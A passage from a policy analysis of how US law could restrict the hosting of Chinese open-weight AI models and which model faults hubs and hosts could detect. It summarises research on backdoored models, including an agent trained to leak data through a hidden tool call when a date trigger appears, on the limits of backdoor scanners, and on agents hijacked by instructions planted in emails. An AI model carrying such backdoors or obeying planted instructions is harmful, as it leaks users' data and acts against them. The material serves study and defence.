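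If Commerce listed Moonshot, American suppliers would need a licence to ship it chips or private software, and would be unlikely to get one. A cloud provider might also have to stop sending Moonshot unpublished technical work, such as code that makes K3 run faster. The provider could still download the weights and serve them to customers, and could probably keep paying Moonshot its share of the revenue. The bigger effect might be on Moonshot's reputation, since some banks and public companies would avoid a listed developer even where the rules allowed them to deal with it.

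Treasury sanctions would affect hosts more directly. If Treasury blocked Moonshot's property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), Americans could no longer do business with the company. Amazon would have to stop the payments. It would probably also have to stop serving K3, because the model's licence requires large hosts to have an agreement with Moonshot.

A hub that stores the files for free would have a better defence, because IEEPA doesn't allow the president to restrict imports of "informational materials" such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on this exception in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Nobody knows whether a court would count model weights as informational materials.

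### Supply-chain rules

The Commerce Department's rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) fit hosting much better. They let the department prohibit transactions in technology supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. The rules define transactions to include managed services and the hosting of applications for consumers to download. According to Just Security, Commerce could use them to stop American firms from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to services in China.

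Commerce has used the power in two ways. In June 2024 it banned the antivirus software of one Russian company, Kaspersky. Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services, and antivirus software has deep access to the computer it protects, so Commerce found the risk unacceptable regardless of how well the product worked. Sellers had to stop selling it within weeks, and Kaspersky had to stop updating it that September. People who kept using the software faced no penalty.

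A ban on Moonshot could follow the same pattern, with a date by which Hugging Face, Fireworks and Microsoft had to stop offering its models. Kaspersky's customers had a reason to switch because antivirus software becomes useless fairly quickly without updates, but a saved copy of K3 will work just as well next year as it does today. The justification would also need to change, because Moonshot has no access to a copy of K3 in an American data centre.

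In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule on connected vehicles that prohibits certain communications and self-driving technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction, so the department doesn't need a new investigation for each supplier. A similar rule for AI would cover new labs as soon as they opened. A Just Security article recommends that the government first test Chinese models, then use the results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

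The vehicle rule exempts open-source software unless a company has modified it for proprietary purposes and not shared the result. If a rule on AI used the same wording, it could exempt a model on Hugging Face but cover a modified, unshared version in an American firm's product. Commerce could also decide that model weights don't qualify, because the exemption requires source code that people can read.

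ICTS rules rest on the same emergency powers act as sanctions, so a hub could again argue that weights are informational material.

### The TikTok law

Congress can avoid that argument by passing its own law, as it did for TikTok in April 2024. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act made it illegal for app stores to distribute TikTok, and for hosting companies to support its distribution, unless its Chinese owner ByteDance sold it. The law defines hosting to include file storage and cloud services. Violators face a penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who gets or keeps the app through their services. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum penalty was around $850 billion.

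The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but applied a moderately strict test because Congress objected to who controlled the app, not to what people posted on it. The concern about data collection was enough for the law to pass that test, and it also helped that TikTok could stay in the US if ByteDance sold it.

Apple and Google removed TikTok as the law took effect. On his first day back in office, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The app stores did not restore TikTok until February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face penalties. Trump extended the pause repeatedly, and ByteDance did not hand control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture until January 2026.

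For about a year, some of the largest companies in the world openly did what an act of Congress prohibited, relying on letters from the attorney general. A president might suspend a similar law for AI models just as easily, especially while negotiating with Beijing. But the size of the penalty clearly mattered to the companies, since they took the app down at once and needed written assurances before they restored it.

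The existing law does not cover K3. Apart from TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, it applies only to services that a foreign-controlled company operates, that have more than a million monthly users, and that let people post and view content. Fireworks, not Moonshot, operates the K3 service that Fireworks sells. Congress would have to write a new definition to cover models. A fine per user would also be difficult to apply to a hub, which counts downloads but does not know how many people use each copy.

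Other governments have also restricted foreign software through app stores and internet providers. In 2020, India ordered intermediaries to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority restricted DeepSeek's handling of Italians' data, and DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in South Korea for about two months while it addressed the regulator's concerns. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems. All these measures concerned apps or public bodies, and local companies could still host DeepSeek's weights. China's registration rule for public chatbots restricts hosts more than any of these measures do.

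### Government purchasing

The main bills in Congress would use the government's own buying power. On 1 October 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describe its main provisions:

- Federal agencies could not use or buy AI models from "foreign entities of concern", and would have to remove any they already had.
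- They could not buy software that relies on such a model, even from an American company.
- The White House budget office would have 60 days after enactment to issue the detailed rules.
- Law enforcement, national security and security research would have limited exceptions.

A host could comply by excluding Chinese models from what it sells to agencies while still offering them to everyone else. This is fairly easy for a cloud provider with a separate government catalogue, but harder for a coding tool that sends each task to whichever model is cheapest.

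Congress was stricter with Huawei. A 2018 law generally bars agencies from contracting with a company that relies on Huawei equipment for any important system, even one unrelated to the company's government work. A similar rule for AI would force Microsoft and Amazon to choose between their federal contracts and Kimi K3, and the contracts are surely worth more.

The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would widen last year's Pentagon ban. Section 1651 would require the Pentagon to prohibit models associated with ten companies named by CTB with Zhou Zhou, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Zhipu and Huawei. It would also restrict derivative models, whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model, whether through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save space).

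The Senate provision would restrict models based on which model they were derived from, so a Qwen model would stay restricted even after an American company had renamed it or heavily retrained it. The EU's test for altered models depends mostly on how much computing someone used to alter them.

It also creates some awkward cases. An American laboratory might use Qwen to write a tenth of the practice questions for an otherwise original model. It is unclear whether that would make the model "substantially" derived from Qwen, and a contractor buying the finished product may not know that Qwen was involved. The next section of the bill, on an AI "bill of materials" (usually a list of the components inside a product), is presumably meant to help with this.

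Neither section 1651 nor the FIREWALL Act was law in mid-October. Section 1651 is part of the defence bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), which the committee reported on 15 June and which is now on the Senate's calendar. The House would also have to agree to the section before it could take effect. The FIREWALL Act was much less advanced, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Section 1651 has the better chance of becoming law because defence bills usually pass every year.

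### The disclosure plan and the House report

In November 2026 the administration was considering a milder measure that would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury Department and Kratsios' office had discussed the plan, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), which carries the Reuters story. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Officials hoped embarrassment would discourage the use of Chinese models, without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. A bill with a similar aim advanced in Congress in September. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

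The disclosure duty would fall on companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service assistant runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It would affect model hosting platforms indirectly, because a business that must declare its models will ask its cloud provider what they are. Airbnb replied that it relies "overwhelmingly" on American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved US-based providers. A bare notice that Airbnb uses Qwen would omit this, so customers might easily assume that their messages go to China.

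Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a much tougher report on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China had spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that a House committee warned about in 2012. Small rural phone companies kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They expect Chinese models to be a worse problem because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

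The evidence from the three companies supports only part of this. Cursor is a good example of hidden origins, since the public learned that its Composer 2 model was built on a Moonshot model only when an independent developer worked it out. Dependence looks less serious. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and told investigators that replacing one could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending data directly to China.

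The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). A cloud provider would have to keep these records if its customers needed them for government work. The proposals would control where companies use the models but would not make Hugging Face or Microsoft liable for offering them.

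The chairmen also asked Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing resources. They did so hours after he returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. Moolenaar welcomed the disclosure plan too. Reuters had found in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, so the government would have to disclose its own use if the plan covered public bodies as well as companies.

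## Which faults in a foreign model could a hub or host find?

The American proposals assume that a Chinese model can harm the people and businesses that use it. Critics allege six kinds of fault: malicious code in the model's files, data sent abroad, hidden backdoors, weak resistance to instructions planted in the material a model reads, insecure code written by the model, and political slant. A hub can easily check for malicious code because it only has to scan the files. It would have to run the model, as an inference host already does, to find most of the other faults, and no existing test can rule out a backdoor.

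Running a model on local computers stops its developer from receiving the prompts. The other five faults remain.

### Malicious code in model files

Many older models come in a format called pickle, the Python programming language's usual way of saving data. A pickle file can contain commands as well as numbers, and a computer runs those commands as it loads the file. Someone who opens what looks like a language model may therefore be running a program that steals their passwords.

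A scanner can look for such commands without running the model. It lists what the file would do on loading and flags anything that loading a model doesn't require, such as starting another program. The check takes very little computation because the scanner can skip the weights, which make up nearly all of a large model. It is largely reliable for known attacks but can miss new ones, such as when an attacker packs the file in an unusual way.

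A safer file format avoids most of the problem. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, stores the numbers and a short description of how they fit together, with no place for commands. Hartford, who makes uncensored open models, points out in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that DeepSeek's weights are "just safetensor data". Some models also come with separate program files, which a hub has to scan like any other software.

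Foreign origin is a poor guide to whether a model contains an attack that a free scanner might catch. A famous laboratory in Beijing would risk its worldwide reputation by planting one, while an anonymous uploader in any country would risk only an account.

### Data sent abroad

The Berlin complaint concerned DeepSeek's app, not its weights, which can't send data anywhere by themselves. Hartford suggests that doubters run DeepSeek's model at home with a network monitor open, and predicts that they will see no data leave the machine.

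Unlike a model that only answers questions, an agent can use tools such as email or a web browser to send data out. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that researchers trained to leak data through an extra tool call whenever the stated date was in 2026. The user saw the same reply whether or not the leak took place. A host or customer can prevent much of this by letting an agent connect only to approved addresses, but a hub has no control over how people set up their agents.

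Customers sending ordinary prompts are most likely to be unsure where their data goes when they use a router, which may send a request for Kimi K3 to Moonshot's own service or to an American host. The router's operator knows which one it is using, so it could easily tell the customer.

### Hidden backdoors

The leaking agent had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a word, date or topic. A model learns a backdoor from training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Those examples could come from the developer, someone who retrains the model and uploads it again, or a stranger who puts poisoned text where developers will collect it.

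A file scanner can't find a backdoor because a backdoored model contains no malicious commands. It has the same kinds of numbers as a clean model and performs the same arithmetic with them. Testers can try different inputs and watch the results, but there are far too many inputs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible two-token triggers and a million billion three-token ones. If a test finds nothing, the model may be clean, or the testers may not have tried the right phrase.

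Microsoft's researchers found a shortcut that relies on models' tendency to memorise some of the poisoned examples. Their scanner has the model generate text without a prompt and searches the output for traces of a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For backdoors that made a model write insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, it reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, about one two-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.

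The shortcut works only if the trigger appears in the generated text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied the same kind of sampling to a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Almost none of the 512 generated texts came close to the trigger.

In *ToxScreen*, the broadest recent test, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in roughly 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, then tried to recover the triggers. Much like a hub, they had the weights but no training data or clean copy for comparison. However, they knew which bad behaviour to look for, which a hub would not.

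Three automated search methods never recovered a trigger, but a simpler method found it wherever the backdoor worked well. This method tried each of about 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. However, the researchers had put the planted trigger on the list. A real tester wouldn't know the trigger, and could list every single token but not every phrase. Most of the models were also trained on data in which one example in ten was poisoned, and a careful attacker might use fewer.

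Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They suggest treating a model as suspicious if jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) work on it unusually well. That sign would be hard to use on DeepSeek's models, because weak safety training would also make them easy to jailbreak.

An inference host, unlike a hub, can monitor a model's internal activity while customers use it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors recognised when models were about to act on a backdoor, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Researchers had planted these backdoors, so the result may not hold for a model built to avoid detection. A host could also check an agent's actions, but *SilentCall* cites an attack on tool-using agents that two existing guardrail products failed to stop.

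A hub can easily check whether an uploader has changed more of a model than they admit. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared two abliterated models with their originals. One differed in 100 blocks of numbers and the other in 144, and these were exactly the blocks their makers had declared. The same comparison could reveal a repackager's undeclared changes. It can't show what a declared change does or detect a backdoor that the original developer planted.

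Foreign origin matters here mainly because it could supply a motive for planting a backdoor. A government that can give a laboratory secret orders could demand one, which is a reasonable worry about China. Hartford stresses that the US government's 2025 report on DeepSeek contained no evidence of a backdoor. But the report's published findings were about performance, cost, jailbreaks, censorship and resistance to planted instructions, so the lack of such evidence is only a weak sign that there are no backdoors. Just Security counts backdoors among what governments can measure and write into standards. That seems too optimistic, because a scan that finds no backdoor could not justify certifying a model, even though a scan that detects one could justify refusing it.

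### Instructions planted in what a model reads

An AI agent sorting a company's email may open a message that tells it to forward everyone's login codes to a stranger, and mistake this for an order from its user. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this agent hijacking. It happens because a language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has to learn to treat them differently.

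In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4). Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. In one task, R1 tried to send out security codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

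Hartford calls the evaluation a "political hit piece" and complains that CAISI left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama. CAISI did include OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are public, but the "12 times" figure compares DeepSeek with frontier models. Part of the gap could therefore reflect how much each company spends on security training, regardless of its country.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports that explanation. It covers a Chinese model from June 2026, made by Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The testers gave each model four malicious tasks, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents, and picked the most effective of 31 public attacks for each combination of model and task. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

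The testers also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. This harder test covered only one task and one hiding place, with five runs. The American models ran with their developers' additional filters, while GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would for someone hosting it alone. A host could add its own filters, which might close some of the gap.

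Chinese models were easier to hijack in 2025, but a buyer in 2026 would learn more from a model's test results than from its country of origin. A host can run such tests before offering a model, since CAISI needed only the weights from Hugging Face and rented computers to run them on. A host can also filter incoming documents and make an agent ask for permission before it sends anything.

### Insecure code

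A programmer who asks a model for a login page may get one that works but lets anyone in. All models sometimes make such mistakes because they learn from public code, much of it carelessly written. The specific allegation against DeepSeek is that politics makes its code less secure.

The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks. It added irrelevant details to the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's request. The code might be "for a financial institution" or for an organisation "run by the Falun Gong", a religious movement banned in China. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, which made 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model graded the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person also graded 85 of the answers, and measured against those grades, the AI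 grader was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added details. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of answers had severe flaws. The widely repeated claim that political topics raise the rate by up to half comes from this result. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, while Western models almost always wrote it.

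Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. The 20 extra failures could partly be luck, because the headline version was chosen from 121 versions. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the Falun Gong had statistically significant effects, but it gives no table of rates. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out the worst cases and notes that a Western open model had a baseline of 16%, not far below R1's.

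A team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and failed, as gersonkroiz reports in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. Even prompts that stressed Falun Gong ties far more heavily had no clear effect. But the team's grader marked 85% of R1's baseline code as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase, and the team had no security background and lacked many details of the original design. The failure therefore casts doubt on CrowdStrike's result but does not refute it.

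Other research makes the claimed effect plausible but does not clearly support a political cause. *The Language of Security* (2026) found that the grammar of a request changed how often Qwen, Athene and Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote insecure code. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found no systematic link between a user's described identity and code security in an OpenAI open model or Gemini 2.5.

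CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone. It suggests that training the model to follow the party line taught it to associate certain names with bad things, and that this affected its work in general. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* lists deliberate sabotage and poor training data from regions such as Tibet as other possibilities. CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often in a more extreme form, in a smaller model made by training Llama on R1's answers. If the effect is real, distillation can carry it into a model whose original weights are American.

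Ordinary security flaws in the code a model writes may matter more to most buyers. In *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 produced secure code in 37 of 75 baseline cases, the lowest score of four models. The other three were closed American models, so again the difference could reflect cost or openness rather than nationality. A host can run a code scanner on the model's answers, but the customer usually has the rest of the program and can test the code in place, as CrowdStrike advises.

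### Political slant

Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so a developer has a legal reason to train a model to give the official view. Chinese origin makes this fault more likely, and the link is clearer than for any of the other five.

CAISI's evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The test used 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The rates were fairly low. Ticong reports that 5% of V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese repeated such narratives, compared with 2% to 3% for American models.

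In December 2025 CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It used a larger set of questions than before, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little agreement in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which was still the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

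Just Security writes that CAISI has found this slant "deepening with every new Chinese model" in every language. These figures don't support that, since R1-0528 was older than both V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Newer evidence from CAISI is lacking, because its GLM-5.2 assessment did not test for slant, CAISI (2026) reported only capability and cost for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 focused on hacking.

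Slant can also enter an American model. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked two models and their abliterated versions to judge 22 pairs of opposing statements, mostly about Taiwan. One of the models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, had a 0.91 probability of agreeing that "Taiwan is part of the PRC" when the question used the simplified characters of mainland China. When it used the traditional characters of Taiwan, the probability was 0.06. Web pages may be part of the reason. In 740,000 Chinese documents, simplified text about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as traditional text did. Nvidia also lists training data generated with Chinese developers' models, but Ko could not tell whether that played a part.

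The other model was Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Removing its refusals got it to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, but its answers in both scripts and in English still affirmed that Taiwan belongs to the PRC. Ko scored answers from −1 for Beijing's position to +1 for Taiwan's, and a four-sentence system prompt raised this version's scores to at least +0.93. Ko has an obvious stake in the subject, and all four models were heavily compressed copies. But the gap between the two scripts doesn't depend on whose position counts as correct.

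A host could reduce slant on a known topic with very little effort by adding instructions to customers' requests. But it would have to choose the topics and the wording, and many customers would object to a cloud company adding political instructions. The slant hardly matters for a firm that uses Qwen to sort invoices, but it matters much more for a search engine or a school.

### The cost of checking

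A test like CrowdStrike's is affordable for a single model. At GLM-5.2's list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 30,250 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $270, or about $1,300 if the model reasons at length and uses 10,000 tokens per answer. Grading and staff would add to that. A search for single-token backdoors that follows the *ToxScreen* pattern needs 3.6 million answers, which would cost about $1,600 at 100 tokens each.

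Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release and published it nine days later, while companies were selling access to Kimi K3 within three days of getting the weights. Faster testing is possible, since CAISI examined DeepSeek-R1 within a week, according to Just Security. Just Security also estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing programme at CAISI.

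One test also doesn't cover every version of a model. CAISI warns that the same weights may give different results on a commercial host, especially in security tests, and further training can change the results again. A hub could publish results for the original file, but a host would need to test the service it sells.

The costs below are rough estimates for one model.

| Fault | Can a hub find it? | Can an inference host find or reduce it? | Rough cost |
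|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in files | Yes, for known methods | Yes, with the same scan before loading | Usually under a dollar |
| Data sent abroad | No, it depends on who runs the model | Yes, it knows where its servers are and can limit an agent's connections | Low, mostly network settings |
| Hidden backdoor | Sometimes, by running the model; it can't rule one out | Sometimes; it can also monitor internal activity and agents' actions | Thousands of dollars or more, with no guarantee |
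| Planted instructions | Only by running the model | Yes, with tests, filters and approval steps | Hundreds to thousands of dollars, plus continuous filtering |
| Insecure code | Only by running the model | Partly, by scanning answers; the customer can test more fully | Hundreds to low thousands of dollars, plus grading |
| Political slant | Only by running the model | Yes on known topics, with tests and a system prompt | A few dollars of computing, plus staff to write and mark questions |

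## Would duties on hubs and hosts keep dangerous capabilities out of reach?

A model can be free of malicious code, backdoors and political slant and still be dangerous, because it may competently help a criminal. The victims won't have chosen the model, so labels and customers' own tests don't protect them. A duty on a hub or host would help them only if it kept the model away from people who couldn't easily get the same help elsewhere.

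### What a model adds to existing tools

A model's marginal risk is the extra harm it makes possible, beyond what the same person could already do with search engines, ordinary software, hired experts and other models. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk because plenty of videos teach it, but one that let someone with no training break into a hospital's network would add a great deal.

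The best closed models are relevant to this comparison only for people who can get them to help. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A weaker open model that never refuses can therefore help a criminal more than a stronger closed one. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $15, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

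The marginal risk of a new model shrinks as open models accumulate. Once thousands of people have a strong hacking model, a hub prevents little harm by refusing to host a second one of equal strength. But a regulator who compared each new model only with the last one could approve a long series of small increases in capability that added up to a very large one. Also comparing each model with the tools of a year or two earlier would reveal the larger increase.

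The essay on dri.es turns the idea into a test for governments that want to block a release. They should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. "Catastrophic" here means mass deaths or something comparable, so it excludes fraud and ordinary break-ins. In July 2026 the essay's author had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but expected one eventually. The second part of the test is also useful for milder duties, because a rule protects nobody if it only moves downloads to a website in another country.

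### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that publishes weights can't recall the copies. UK AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the chance to monitor for misuse and to improve safeguards as people find holes in them. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards trained into them, often with little effort.

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, points out that people can also strip safety features from closed models, for instance through further training, and argues that this is no reason to leave the features out. That seems right. But the developer of a closed model can shut the offending account once it notices, which isn't possible with an open model because there is no account.

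There is also reason for caution while a new model's capabilities are unknown, because nobody can reverse a mistaken release. A hub that holds back a harmless model for a month can still list it afterwards, though the delay leaves its users somewhat worse off.

### How well Chinese open models can hack

On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the British and American testing bodies jointly released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The study covers two main tests of the model's hacking ability.

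ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

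The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the best American models to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once somebody tells it to and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target.

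K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The results therefore show which model is better at hacking, but they overstate the help a criminal would get from an ordinary account with an American company.

The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 and found it strong on shorter technical tasks. The model was especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack by adapting publicly known techniques, according to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. An expert could do much of that without K3, so K3 adds risk mostly by helping people who have some access to a system but lack the skill to exploit it.

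The reassuring part of the K3 study went out of date within weeks. In August, Z.ai (Zhipu) announced GLM-5.3 and reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The best closed models scored 76% to 78%. Z.ai's figures for K3 and GLM-5.2 match the two governments' almost exactly, so its GLM-5.3 figure is easier to believe. In tests by the company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model so far, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

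The most worrying result involved Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes security fixes in its public code shortly before it ships them to users, and attackers can study a fix to work out the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 used these fixes to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack took at most 48 hours to develop and cost about $1,000 in computing.

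Few attackers could do this before, because it took either special access to a closed model or a lot of time and expertise. The marginal risk is therefore real, though smaller than one might infer from the $1,000 figure. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building the test environment and early trials. They spent a similar sum attacking Chrome and failed.

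Moonshot tried to limit this kind of ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The original K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, but eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, so a criminal who found K3.1 Pro inadequate could download that instead.

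### How far open models lag behind closed ones

On 16 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. UK AISI had earlier measured a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, shorter than the six-to-ten-month lag for open models released during most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

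The lag in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, compared with about three months in an October 2025 estimate.

The lag gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model and gave access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Five months later an open model had similar abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but all of them failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but UK AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models.

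A developer created that head start by restricting a closed model, and no hub was involved. A duty on hubs could at best lengthen the head start.

### Biological risk

There is much less evidence about biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of dual-use biology tasks, whose answers could be used for medicine or for a weapon, and the model refused none of them. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks.

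In a demonstration MacCarthy describes, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and received an answer.

These results show that open models will answer such questions, but not how much the answers add to what a person could already do. An answer may contain mistakes that a beginner can't spot, and growing a virus takes laboratory skill, equipment and materials that a model file doesn't supply. A better test would compare beginners who had the model with beginners who had only the internet. Without such results, a hub has little basis for deciding which models pose too great a biological risk to list.

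### Before upload, at the hub or at the host

A duty could take effect before the developer uploads the weights, when the hub lists them, or when a host runs them for customers.

Before upload, the developer still has the only copy, so a delay affects everyone. Chinese developers already leave a gap between announcing a model and publishing it. Moonshot waited eleven days with K3 and planned to wait up to twelve with K3.1 Pro, while Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. Z.ai used that time to test and strengthen safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Both companies chose to wait, and an American or European regulator could hardly have ordered them to.

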